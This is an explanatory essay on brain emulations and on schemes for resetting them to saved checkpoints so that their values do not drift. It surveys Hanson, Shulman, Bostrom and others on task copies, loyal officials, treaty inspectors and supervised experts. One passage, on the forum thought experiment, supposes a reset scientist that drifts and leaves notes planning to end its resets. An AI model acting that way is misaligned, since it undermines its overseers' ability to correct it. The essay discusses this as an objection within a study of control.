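# Resetting brain emulations to saved states, and what it does to the grounds for trusting them

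## Brain emulations, saved states and value drift

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human being. Philosophers, economists and AI safety researchers write about emulations partly because an operator could save an emulation's complete state and later restart it from there, which can't be done with a living brain. Several of these writers propose restarting emulated workers often, so that they never have time to change into people their employers haven't tested. Restarting also erases whatever a worker has learned since the state was saved. That is awkward because people usually trust a colleague based on what the colleague has learned and done.

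### What an emulation is, and how far off one is

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues call a model a simulation if its outputs match those of the brain, and an emulation only if it also produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asked it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for trust because no employer can test a worker on every situation in advance. The article *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) describes the behaviour of a faithful emulation as "trustworthy by construction", meaning that if the builders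 have copied the causes, the right behaviour in new situations should follow.

To make a brain emulation, researchers record the activity of neurons in living brains. They also preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph the sections and trace every neuron and every synapse (the junction through which one neuron acts on another). They then build a computer model from this wiring and connect it to a real or virtual body. To run the model, they also need numbers such as the strength of each synapse. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that brain images do not yet yield these numbers, and that many different sets of numbers can produce the same recorded activity. They propose training a machine-learning system to predict the numbers from the images. The training data would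 have to come from tissue that researchers had both measured while it was active and imaged in molecular detail, and no standard collection of such data exists.

Complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses exist for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest mapped piece of human brain is about one cubic millimetre, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Size is less of an obstacle than it was. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, used a Chinese supercomputer to run a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. But they generated its connections statistically from brain scans and held every synapse fixed, so the model reproduces no actual person and cannot learn. In March 2026 the head of the startup Eon Systems announced that the company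 had uploaded a fruit fly. Its brain model issued only simple commands such as "go forward", while a separately built body model, which could already walk, moved the legs. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short list of rules in place of the brain model would have produced much the same video. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". Maximilian Schons, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades", but Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, write that detailed emulations "may not be feasible for decades, if ever".

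Of everything still missing from brain emulations, learning matters most here. A living brain alters its own connections as it works, and Zanichelli and colleagues put this ability, including the growth and loss of connections, at the emulation end of their scale. Most demonstrations so far leave it out, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a sceptical memo written with help from a language model. An emulation with frozen connections might keep a person's behaviour for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so it could hardly hold a job. A useful emulation has to be able to change, and the mechanism that lets it learn its work may also let its aims shift.

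The memo describes another source of change that affects only copies. Neuroscientists know little about the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, and those rules seem sensitive to small chemical differences. For instance, common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and lack of sleep impairs memory consolidation. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as the right person and then become less like them, much as long-term drug use changes someone. An interview on the first day would probably not reveal the fault.

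### Checkpoints, runs, resets and forks

Suppose brain emulation works, and a fictional engineer, Ruth, has spent twenty years working on the equipment that keeps faults in a power grid from spreading. She agrees to a scan, and a grid company starts the emulation. After several weeks of tests, the company is satisfied with her judgment and honesty, and it stores her complete state at nine o'clock on a Monday. This stored state is a *checkpoint*. Each time the company starts Ruth from it, the company begins a *run*, which is a single period of activity that may last an hour or several years.

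To *reset* Ruth, the company ends the run and starts a new one from the checkpoint. She loses everything she learned in the old run, and to her it is again nine o'clock on that Monday, just after her tests. The company can also *fork* her by starting two or more runs from the same checkpoint. If one Ruth investigates a failed transformer while another reviews control software, their experiences differ from the first minute.

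In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to work out what a society of cheap emulations would be like. He estimates that emulations could afford to store an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experience. The cost of running one would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. He also assumes that brains will remain poorly understood, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise an emulated mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. If he is right about that, a company that dislikes a change in Ruth's values could not simply find the altered value and change it back. It could restore a copy of her saved before the change, but that copy would lack everything else she has learned since.

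*Value drift* is a change in what a mind wants that its earlier self, or the people relying on it, would reject. If Ruth learns during a run which alarms she can safely ignore, she has gained skill but still wants the same things. Her values would have drifted if she came to care more about a clean record than about the grid and began leaving near misses out of her reports, which the Ruth of Monday morning would have been ashamed to do.

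### Why drift is a greater worry in emulations than in people

People's values change too, and employers accept this, but a human career lasts only a few decades, and the people around a worker age at the same pace and can notice changes. Ruth might work for longer than any human has lived, and nobody has evidence of what a human mind is like at three hundred. Hanson expects brains to become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments, so that emulations must retire within a few subjective centuries (centuries as they experience them). In a thought experiment by Bradley and Saad, the performance of an emulation called Emma drops drastically if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. Hanson's figure is an extrapolation, Emma's is stipulated, and both concern ability more than values. Still, if a mind has changed that much, tests from its first weeks are poor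 evidence of what it is like now.

Ruth's surroundings would also be unfamiliar. She would live mostly in virtual places, work beside copies of herself and know that her employer could stop or restart her at any time. What people know about how steady human character is comes from humans with bodies, families and neighbours. The sceptical memo doubts that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in "the extremely unusual circumstances" it would meet. The company's tests can cover only the circumstances it thought of.

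The subjective time an emulation lives through in a run is the calendar time multiplied by its speed relative to a human brain. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar day is 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. At that speed, if Ruth's supervisors leave at five in the afternoon and return at nine the next morning, she lives through almost two years while they are away.

| Calendar time between inspections | At 5 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
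|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (overnight) | 3.3 days | 67 days | 1.8 years |
| 1 day | 5 days | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 35 days | 1.9 years | 19 years |
| 30 days | 150 days | 8.2 years | 82 years |

At the highest of these speeds, Ruth would reach Emma's hundred years in about 37 calendar days. Someone who has worked with a person for two years can often tell that the person has changed. Ruth's supervisors would meet someone two years older every morning, and would have only the records of the night's work to explain the difference.

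They could pause Ruth while they inspect her, but that reduces the speed they are paying for. Suppose they examine her every 30 subjective days and each examination takes one calendar day. At 1,000 times human speed, 30 subjective days pass in 43 minutes. Ruth would then run for 43 minutes and stop for a day, over and over, averaging about 29 times human speed. It is hard to combine close human supervision with a thousandfold speed-up. Other fast minds could do the supervising, but somebody would have to vouch for them too.

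The first emulations may run far slower than 1,000 times human speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates one to five times human speed, with each emulation using about 20,000 high-end processors. A detailed brain model has to advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the processors must synchronise after each step. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish within 10 microseconds, but the computing alone would take about 11. This is a rough calculation for present-day hardware, whereas Hanson imagines a mature industry in which a thousandfold speed is typical. If the lower estimate is right, the overnight problem would nearly disappear for a time, but the problems of a long life and strange surroundings would remain.

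### Emulations as a route to safer AI

Much of the interest in keeping emulations unchanged comes from an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of work. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that a sufficiently intelligent system rearranges the world to suit its goals, that most large rearrangements would kill people, and that such a system could have an enormous range of goals. She concluded that it is very difficult to give a newly designed mind goals that let humanity survive. An emulation gets its goals from a human being. Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AIs and said that they have our values, though she added a "maybe" and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

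She expected emulation to be a short stage, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. She thought that passing through this stage probably improves the odds of a good outcome. Because emulations resemble people, society could prepare many of the safety measures before they arrive. Their speed could also give the leader in a race towards AGI more working time. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader had emulations first, with a similar lead and enough hardware to run them at 1,000 times human speed, its emulated researchers would have four thousand subjective years to design careful safety measures.

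The same speedup also weakens the argument. Four thousand years of research time gives the researchers four thousand years in which to change, many times longer than the few centuries after which Hanson expects an emulation to stop being useful. At five times human speed, the lead shrinks to twenty subjective years, and so does the time available for drift. An emulation is a "known quantity" only at the time of the scan and for as long afterward as its life still resembles that of the person scanned. The memo's author doubts even that the person scanned is a known quantity, since humans are not obviously trustworthy and developers can inspect the internal states of language models far more easily than those of a brain.

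Salamon mentioned that an emulated person could save a copy at a moment of peak productivity and "reboot from disk" if they later felt different. She remarked that "Big Brother" could do the same to keep a person's goals fixed. She also suggested that an operator could repeatedly test one individual, starting from the beginning each time, and then give that individual a carefully limited role. A long project would then consist of many short runs of a person the operator had already examined.

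Resets appeal to Ruth's company because each one brings back the engineer who passed the tests. But the company chose Ruth for her twenty years of practice, and because colleagues had watched her conduct over that time. A run adds to both, as she handles new faults and her supervisors see what she does when something goes wrong. The Ruth who returns at nine o'clock on Monday remembers none of it. If trust rests on experience and history, it is unclear how much of it should survive a reset.

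## The proposals to reset emulations

A company might reset Ruth because she is tired, or because it fears that she will stop wanting what she wanted on Monday morning. Writers on emulation often discuss the two reasons together, since the same procedure serves both. But a night's sleep would refresh Ruth as well as a reset would, and she would keep her memories, so an employer who only wants her rested is choosing the reset because it's cheaper. Sleep would not undo a change in her values. If Ruth learns something useful, an employer who only wants her rested can save her again with the new knowledge, but one who wants her values to stay the same takes a risk with every new save, because it also includes any unwanted change since the last one.

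Most people who describe such schemes are predicting what employers would do or asking what would be possible, and do not recommend the schemes.

### Fresh workers for short jobs

People tire, lose concentration, get bored with repetitive work and sleep for about a third of their lives. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an operator could avoid these limits with emulations. The operator regularly saves an emulation's state and identifies the moment when it was most productive. For each short job, the operator starts a copy from that moment, lets it do the job and then deletes it to free the computer for the next copy. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. That figure is a guess, and the research he cites, on rest breaks and on medical errors during long shifts, concerns tired humans.

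Many jobs take longer than an hour because the worker first has to learn about them. For these, Shulman suggests saving the emulation again once it has learned what it needs, and making the copies from the new save. Suppose the grid company buys a new type of relay and wants Ruth to check thirty substation designs that use it. She studies the relay for two hours. The company then saves her and starts thirty copies, each of which reviews one design for an hour. At human speed, the work is finished three hours after she starts studying, and the company has paid for 32 hours of computing. A single Ruth working eight hours a day would have needed four days, but she might have noticed by the tenth design that one contractor kept making the same mistake, which the copies can't do because each sees only one design.

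Hanson expects copies like these, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work in an emulation economy. An emulation makes a *task copy* of itself at the start of a working day, and by the end of the day the copy has either ended or retired, meaning it keeps running at a very slow speed that costs almost nothing. Many tasks take about a subjective hour, which would last 3.6 seconds at a thousand times human speed. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he describes most emulations as copies that last only a few hours.

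Hanson estimates that task copies cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they would have learned from their tasks is lost. Counting hours gives a similar saving. He thinks an emulation might work 12 hours in a subjective day. If it also needs a computer for the other 12, each hour of work takes two hours of computing, and if it works only eight, each takes three. A copy that exists only while it is working doesn't need the extra computing.

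Employers would want to copy people at their best, and Hanson thinks most emulations would be near a peak age of fifty or more subjective years. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, quotes him as saying that deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss", though the reviewer doubts that the copies would agree. The loss looks small to an employer because the copy loses only an afternoon out of fifty years of experience, but someone had to gain those fifty years without being reset.

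The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that employers would often find it convenient to copy an emulation and switch the copy off later, according to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to part of his book *Superintelligence*. For example, it might be cheaper to erase a tired emulation each evening and start a rested one in its place than to let the tired one sleep. A writer could not work this way, since she would start each morning with no memory of the book so far, but a shop assistant may need to remember a customer for only twenty minutes. Bostrom imagines that employers would keep some emulations running for years in special training, with coaches and assessors, and make millions of fresh copies a day from the best of them.

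Shulman describes a more ruthless form of training, in which an operator could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. Hanson adds that employers would want little variation among workers but a great deal among trainees, because if one trainee in a thousand turns out brilliant, they can copy that one and ignore the rest.

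This division of labour lets a workforce improve even though its workers forget everything. But only the minds in training keep their memories, and they don't deal with real customers or real faults. If one of Ruth's copies meets an unforeseen kind of transformer failure, the Ruth in training will hear about it only if someone thinks to put it into her exercises.

### Fixed loyalties

The same procedure can keep a worker loyal. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Every copy of a saved member starts with the same motives and loyalties, which the operator can examine by testing some of the copies. If the copies ran for long, their different experiences might cause their values to diverge, so they agree to be deleted after a limited time.

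Shulman imagines a government that copies one loyal emulation billions of times to staff its army, civil service and police. Each official works for a short period and is then replaced by a new copy from the same save. There could be as many of these officials as other residents. Because resets preserve whatever loyalties the government has chosen to save, it could use the officials to uphold a liberal democratic constitution or to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction. Shulman points out that it could also use them to make a totalitarian state permanent.

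Salamon made a similar point with her joke about Big Brother. A person can look after herself by choosing to go back to an earlier save, but a ruler who sends her back is controlling what she wants. She also showed a drawing of the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. She said repeated testing and rebooting could come much closer to that kind of predictable control than anyone ever has, although moral objections might prevent it.

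Letting each emulation decide when to be reset would probably work for tiredness, because a tired person usually knows that she is tired and wants to feel better. It would work less well for value drift. Suppose Ruth has started leaving near misses out of her reports. She now considers the omissions harmless, so she has little reason to order a reset that would undo the change. To keep her values fixed, the company needs either a schedule that she accepted in advance or the power to reset her against her will. Whoever has that power also decides which changes count as faults, and a tyrant would count a prison guard's growing doubts about his orders as value drift.

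Bostrom suggests resetting emulations in sensitive posts to stop them from developing subversive plans and conspiracies. This is a slightly different worry, because a worker who was disloyal from the beginning could also plot, and a reset would at least make her start again each time. Bostrom describes what an emulation in such a post might remember on waking. She graduated at the top of her class after years of training and selection, then took a holiday, slept well, and listened to a rousing speech and stirring music. Now she can't wait to start. Her employer has prepared her to be both loyal and productive.

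Here a single saved state has to serve both aims, and the best one for each may differ. Someone who has just heard a rousing speech may work hard and ask few questions, but Ruth's company employs her partly to ask questions. The aims also suit runs of different lengths. A person gets tired within hours, so an employer who wants freshness has reason to reset Ruth every day or even every hour. A settled adult's values usually change over months or years. If the company worried only about drift, it could perhaps let Ruth run for several weeks at a time and keep far more of what she learned, though her strange surroundings might change her faster than ordinary life.

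### Resets that keep secrets

In some jobs, the employer or the person being watched wants the worker to forget. Shulman's example is a treaty between two states that distrust each other, each run by copies from its own superorganism. They agree to restrict a dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's inspectors into its laboratories, because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons will also learn where the permitted ones are.

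Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies from both states. Each team runs inside a program that anyone can inspect and that protects the members from tampering. All members see the same sensor feeds, and each has an independent way to warn the outside world of a violation. Apart from these warnings, they can send only short, public messages, so that nobody can hide information in them. The two states regularly return the whole team to its saved state, which erases everything it saw during the inspection except what it reported.

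Such a team would have trouble noticing gradual change. If a factory adds a little equipment every month, an inspector who doesn't remember last month's visit can't see that it has grown. The team could leave notes for the next inspection, but the inspected state's fear is precisely that inspectors will keep detailed notes about its laboratories.

Hanson expects emulations to use task copies in a similar way for counselling, auditing and police work. A police copy could search someone's private records, report any crimes it found, and then end, so that nothing else it read gets out. He also describes a "safe" that lets one emulation convince another of something without revealing private information. Suppose a software firm wants Ruth to believe that its control program is secure but won't show her the code. The firm's engineer and Ruth each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer,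 where Ruth's copy can read the code and ask whatever she likes. The only output is a single bit from Ruth's copy, meaning yes or no. Ruth trusts the answer because she would have given the same one in her copy's place.

This depends on Ruth's copy being recent enough that its judgment is still hers. It is also the strongest argument for short runs, because the job takes a few hours, uses what Ruth already knows, and produces an answer small enough to pass on without loss.

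### A long project in one-hour pieces

Most research can't be reduced to a yes or a no. "Resetting Gandhi-Einstein", a thought experiment posted on an online forum, is an attempt to combine hourly resets with a very long project. The operator finds an exceptionally ethical and able scientist, uploads them, and runs the emulation at very high speed. Its task is to take over the world or otherwise make sure that powerful AI turns out well for people. After every subjective hour, the operator resets the emulation to its original state. Each run can leave information for the next only in writing, as a virtual book or library.

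At 1,000 times human speed, the scientist would go through 24,000 one-hour runs in a day. That is 2.7 years of work by a person who is never more than an hour older than on the day of the scan. The author was responding to the old worry that power corrupts even people who begin with good intentions, and an hour leaves very little time for that to happen.

Some readers objected that reading the written library would gradually use up the hour. If each run adds one minute of reading that every later run must repeat, the sixty-first run spends its whole hour reading. By then the scientist has done only about thirty hours of work. Better summaries would delay this, but the value of the project would depend on what they leave out. One reader proposed lengthening the run to a subjective week, which seemed short enough to avoid much change in personality and long enough to write down everything important.

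Another objection is that the scientist's values could keep changing from run to run through the notes it leaves, even though the operator deletes its memories. The scientist might come to dislike the resets and leave a plan for ending them, in the library or somewhere else in the world where a later run would find it. No single run would need to drift far, because each could read its predecessors' arguments, find them a little more convincing than they did, and add another.

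The scientist is also alone, and research usually benefits from colleagues with different views. Readers suggested resetting a small community of scholars together. They also wondered why the operator would not edit the scientist's memory to keep only the useful parts. Nobody could do this if brains remain as poorly understood as Hanson assumes.

### Fresh judges and supervised experts

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They focus mainly on newly designed AI systems, which they expect to arrive before emulations and to allow more control over their goals. They write that emulations could carry human goals in great detail, but that each copy might pursue its own happiness and that human values drift more than they need to. Much of what they propose would also apply to emulations. In their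 proposal, how often the institution resets a mind depends on how much that mind needs to know for its work.

For a hard question or a high-stakes decision, the institution starts a judge from the original save. Suppose a storm forces the grid company to cut power to either a hospital or a water treatment plant, and no rule covers the case. The company starts Ruth as she was on Monday morning, tells her what she needs to know about the storm, and asks her to decide. She has had no time to drift, but the company's description of the situation could still influence her. The company might therefore start several Ruths, give them the evidence in different ways, and let them discuss the answer. Some of them could also advise on how to brief the others.

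Finnveden and colleagues think that a majority vote among many minds with slightly different backgrounds could remove value drift that is effectively random. For example, if five judges each had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, a majority would go wrong about once in 860 decisions. But five copies of Ruth are not independent. If she has a blind spot about hospitals at nine o'clock on Monday, all five copies have it and will vote the same way.

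The institution gives work that needs little background to minds that it resets often. A Ruth who checks switching orders against the safety rules doesn't need to remember yesterday's orders. Frequent resets also make her easier to test beforehand, because the company can test a much larger share of the situations she might face in an hour than of those she might face in a year.

Other work needs a long memory. Designing the protection system for a whole new region would take Ruth months, and she would never finish if she forgot everything each evening. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that "constantly resetting every system isn’t compatible with acting competently in the world". It proposes letting such workers keep their memories, retesting them as they learn, and having other minds supervise them. The supervisors would know less about the project and so have had less opportunity to change. In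 research and engineering, for instance, copies that had spent much less time on a problem would have to approve every new insight or design. These copies might misjudge individual steps, but the paper suggests they could prevent catastrophic ones, especially if they had tools for reading the worker's thoughts.

The supervisors have authority over work they understand less well than the designer does. A dangerous relay setting can look much like a safe one to an engineer who hasn't spent months on the system. If the supervisor takes the time to understand the system, she goes through much of what might have changed the designer. If she doesn't, she has to take some of the design on trust, and the company is again relying on the designer, a Ruth it has not reset for months.

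The authors warn that some of their methods, including frequent resets, would raise severe ethical problems if anyone used them on human minds. They also warn that the methods would suppress every kind of change, including changes from reflection and better information that they hope many institutions would welcome.

| Scheme | Aim | Saved state | Length of a run | What the next run receives | Who decides on the reset |
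|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman: short jobs | Freshness | Moment of peak productivity, or a later save after study | Under about an hour | Only what the saved state already contains | The operator, with the copies' consent |
| Shulman: officials | Fixed values | A loyal emulation that has passed its tests | A short period of work | Only what the saved state already contains | The government, with the copies' consent |
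| Shulman: treaty inspectors | Secrecy | The team before it inspects | Not specified | At most the short public messages | The treaty partners |
| Salamon: "reboot from disk" | Freshness or fixed values | Moment of peak productivity | Until the person feels different, or a ruler intervenes | Only what the saved state already contains | The person, or a ruler |
| "Resetting Gandhi-Einstein" | Fixed values | An ethical and able scientist at the start of the project | One subjective hour | A written book or library | The operator, on a fixed schedule |
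| Hanson: task copies | Low cost, sometimes secrecy | The emulation at the start of the working day | From about an hour to a working day | The result of the task, while the original continues | The emulation that makes the copy |
| Bostrom: prepared workers | Freshness and loyalty | A rested and carefully vetted worker | Often one day | Only what the saved state already contains | The employer |
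| *AGI and Lock-in*: fresh judge | Fixed values | The original mind | One question | A new briefing for each case | The institution |
| *AGI and Lock-in*: work needing little background | Fixed values | A well-tested mind | Short | Only what the saved state already contains | The institution |
| *AGI and Lock-in*: work needing much background | Competence, with limits on drift | No routine return to a save | As long as the project needs | The worker keeps its memories | Supervisors who know less about the project |

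## What a reset erases, and whether written notes can replace it

Resetting an emulation keeps what the person learned before the checkpoint and erases what they have learned since. How much this impairs their work therefore depends on when they learned what the job requires. Suppose a hospital emulates a nurse who has looked after newborn babies for thirty years, and resets her every evening. She starts each morning with thirty years of experience and lacks only what she would have learned since the save. If the hospital had instead scanned her on the first day of her first job, daily resets would keep her a beginner no matter how long she worked.

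Most jobs fall somewhere in between. Ruth's checkpoint contains twenty years of work on grid protection, but suppose she did most of that work on other companies' networks. She knows how relays fail, but not that one of this company's lines sags into the trees every hot August. What she knew at the checkpoint is mostly enough to check a standard design. Running the control room in a heatwave takes months of experience with this particular grid, which she will never have if the company resets her every week. The checkpoint also goes out of date. If the company replaces half its relays with a new type, part of Ruth's experience will be with equipment the company no longer has.

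### What Ruth loses, and what people with amnesia keep

Suppose Ruth spends six months designing the protection for a wind farm, and the company then resets her. She loses facts, such as the ratings of forty transformers, but those are in the files. She loses her fluency with a new simulation program, which took weeks of practice. She can look up the finished design, but she no longer remembers the versions she rejected or which part of the final one made her uneasy. She has also forgotten her colleagues, including a contractor who always reports work as finished a week before it is, so she no longer adds a week to the contractor's completion dates.

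The reset also erased Ruth's memory of a mistake. In the second month, she trusted an outdated drawing and nearly approved a setting that would have left a cable unprotected. After that, she checked every drawing against the equipment. The restored Ruth can read the incident report, but so can any other engineer, and she may well read it as a story about someone else's carelessness.

Human amnesia usually erases less than resetting an emulation does. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, a patient known as H.M. could hardly form new conscious memories. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer and fewer errors over three days of practice, although each day he did not remember having tried the task before. According to *Preserved Priming of Novel Objects in Patients with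 Memory Disorders*, amnesic patients can acquire motor and perceptual skills normally, and they also learn to react to a signal that regularly precedes an event. The patients in that paper's experiment benefited from having seen unfamiliar objects before, but did poorly when asked which objects they had seen.

Tastes can survive memory loss too. Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, played unfamiliar melodies to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that often follows long-term alcohol abuse. They also played them to alcoholic and non-alcoholic people of similar age and education without the syndrome. Five minutes later, everyone heard a mixture of old and new melodies and said which they preferred. The patients preferred the old melodies as strongly as the other groups did, but were significantly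 worse at recognising them. A preference for melodies after five minutes is limited evidence about what would survive from a working life, but other evidence points in the same direction. Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, reports on two patients with brain damage from viral infections who learned by trial and error without any sense of remembering. Larry Squire, who led the study, thinks such learning shapes people's preferences and tendencies without their knowledge.

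These patients keep some abilities because their injuries are local. EncycloReader's article on amnesia traces the condition to damage in either the inner part of the temporal lobes or the midline of the diencephalon, a region deep in the brain. Other parts of the brain can still change with practice. A reset returns every synapse to its saved strength, so Ruth loses her practiced skill with the simulation program as well as her memory of it. She also loses her unease about old drawings, along with the memory of why she felt it.

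This thoroughness also makes a reset useful against value drift. If an operator could erase only Ruth's conscious memories of a run, she might keep the likes, dislikes and habits she picked up during it, with no idea where they came from. In one respect a reset is gentler than amnesia like H.M.'s, which made him forget his morning by the afternoon. It leaves Ruth's ability to learn intact, so she can remember the events of a run until it ends.

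### When experience turns into judgment

Six months of work does not guarantee a matching improvement in someone's judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, but they agreed on two conditions. The work must be regular enough that certain signs reliably accompany certain outcomes, and the person must have long practice with quick and clear feedback.

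Chess meets both conditions. By one estimate, a chess master practises for 10,000 hours and learns to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasters for years, and they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. According to Kahneman and Klein, professionals who get late, rare and ambiguous feedback on their mistakes tend to become overconfident, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

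So a reset destroys good judgment only where experience would have produced it. If a bank employed an emulation to pick individual shares, the emulation might gain little from ten years of memories except faith in its own record. The bank could reset it every day while losing almost no skill, and might even benefit. The nurse and the fire commander are in the opposite position, because their surroundings are regular and they learn something each year. Ruth is somewhere between the two. She can learn fast about ordinary faults, because when a line short-circuits, the recorders show within seconds whether her relay tripped correctly. But she may never find out whether she chose the right setting for a storm that comes once in ten years. Kahneman and Klein call such a mixture "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it.

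The length of a run matters because feedback takes time. If feedback takes longer to arrive than the run lasts, the emulation is reset before it can learn from the results of any of its decisions. A run somewhat longer than the delay helps only a little. If results take four months and Ruth runs for six, she sees the results only of decisions she made in her first two months, and has at most two months left to act on them.

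Speed makes this worse for any work that has to wait for the physical world. At 100 times human speed, a subjective week lasts about 1.7 hours of calendar time. If the company reset Ruth every subjective week, she would learn only from results that arrived within those 1.7 hours. The company could freeze her after a decision and wake her to learn the outcome, but the next reset would erase the lesson unless the company kept the version of her that had learned it.

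Short runs also distort what an emulation learns during them, because good and bad consequences often arrive at different times. Suppose Ruth silences an alarm that keeps going off. The control room goes quiet at once and her colleagues thank her. If the alarm was warning of a slow fault, the equipment fails three months later. Ruth would experience the quiet in every run but never the failure, so she would learn each time that silencing the alarm works.

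Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor with a similar problem. He accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, but he checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. He had plenty of feedback, and all of it seemed to confirm his hunches. Finding the error would have required following the patients long enough to notice what they had in common, which a doctor reset every evening could not do.

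### One template for every job

In a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected to relying on a very good checkpoint in place of workers who learn. He argued that a group will innovate much less if its one central emulation permits only brief copies of itself. People in an ordinary workforce adapt to different jobs, but brief copies don't last long enough to do so. If the company lets them run for longer, it may have no easy way to combine what they have learned into one mind. It would then have to pick a single copy for all jobs, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's best specialist.

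Suppose one copy of Ruth spends a year working on wind farms while another works on hospital supplies. The first learns to expect power that comes and goes within minutes, and the second learns never to trust a backup generator that nobody has tested this month. If the company saves either copy as its new template, it loses what the other learned, and if it keeps the original Ruth, it loses what both learned.

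Shulman had already partly answered this in the paper Hanson was criticising, where he proposed saving an emulation again after it has studied for a task and building new templates from the best-trained copies. These proposals don't require a single template for all jobs, so the company could save both the wind-farm Ruth and the hospital Ruth and start copies of whichever one it needs. Hanson himself expects that workers doing some range of tasks will all be copies of one intensively trained emulation. He and Shulman disagree mainly about how wide a range of tasks one template can cover.

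Saving a new state preserves learning that a reset would have erased, but it also gives the company another mind to test. If Ruth's work has ten specialities, the company has ten saved Ruths, and each had months in which her aims could shift. Hanson doubts that a large mind's values are easy to separate from the rest of it. As parts of the mind adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too, and he expects that finding and removing the differences could be expensive.

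The company must also know which Ruth is worth saving. Suppose a thousand copies each make ten decisions where either choice is equally likely to turn out well. On average, about one copy will get all ten right by luck. If the company saved her as its new template, it would be copying an engineer with no special skill who might reasonably believe she had some. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance are prone to this illusion. Picking the best of many copies is safe for work like chess, where better players reliably win more, but dangerous for work like forecasting, where skill is also hardest to test.

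The company may also learn only after six months that one short run found a better way to set relays, and by then it will have reset Ruth many times. It could store the final state of every run and go back to the right one later. Hanson's estimates of storage costs suggest it could afford to. But that Ruth will not have worked during those six months. Restoring her recovers one good idea, but the company still has to choose between her and every other Ruth who has learned something since.

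### What an expert can write down

Handover notes remove the need to choose between minds, because a new run can read notes from any number of earlier runs. How much the notes can replace depends on how much an expert can put into words, and experts are often unaware of the cues they rely on.

Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers then took them through specific incidents in detail and found a range of signs, including some not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and a new colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a second hospital and wrote a training programme for new nurses, which spread widely.

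This is good evidence that people can write down more of their judgment than they think. But it took an outside interviewer and nurses who remembered particular babies. A tired engineer typing a summary in the last ten minutes of her run would have produced much less. If the grid company wants Ruth's knowledge, it should interview her while she still remembers the incidents, and it must pay for the time. The nurses' programme teaches beginners what to look for, but they may still be slower to see it than someone who has watched hundreds of infants.

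For some judgments, a written rule is better than the expert. Kahneman and Klein report an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, who gave 29 clinicians the personality-test results of 861 patients and asked them to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the eleven test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used no extra information but, unlike the clinicians, applied the same weights every time. Where Ruth's decisions depend on a few numbers, and the company has many similar past cases with clear results, it could write her judgment down as a formula and lose nothing in a reset.

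Kahneman and Klein stress that those conditions are demanding. Whoever writes the formula must know which facts matter, and circumstances must not change so much that the formula becomes obsolete. Much of what Ruth learned on the wind farm was about one project, and there were no similar cases to calculate from.

### Strangers finishing one another's work

Ought (2018), an organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, built two web applications to test what people can do with very little background. In Mosaic, participants broke a question into smaller questions, which others answered and could break up further. Relay did not impose this structure, so that Ought could see what methods people would invent.

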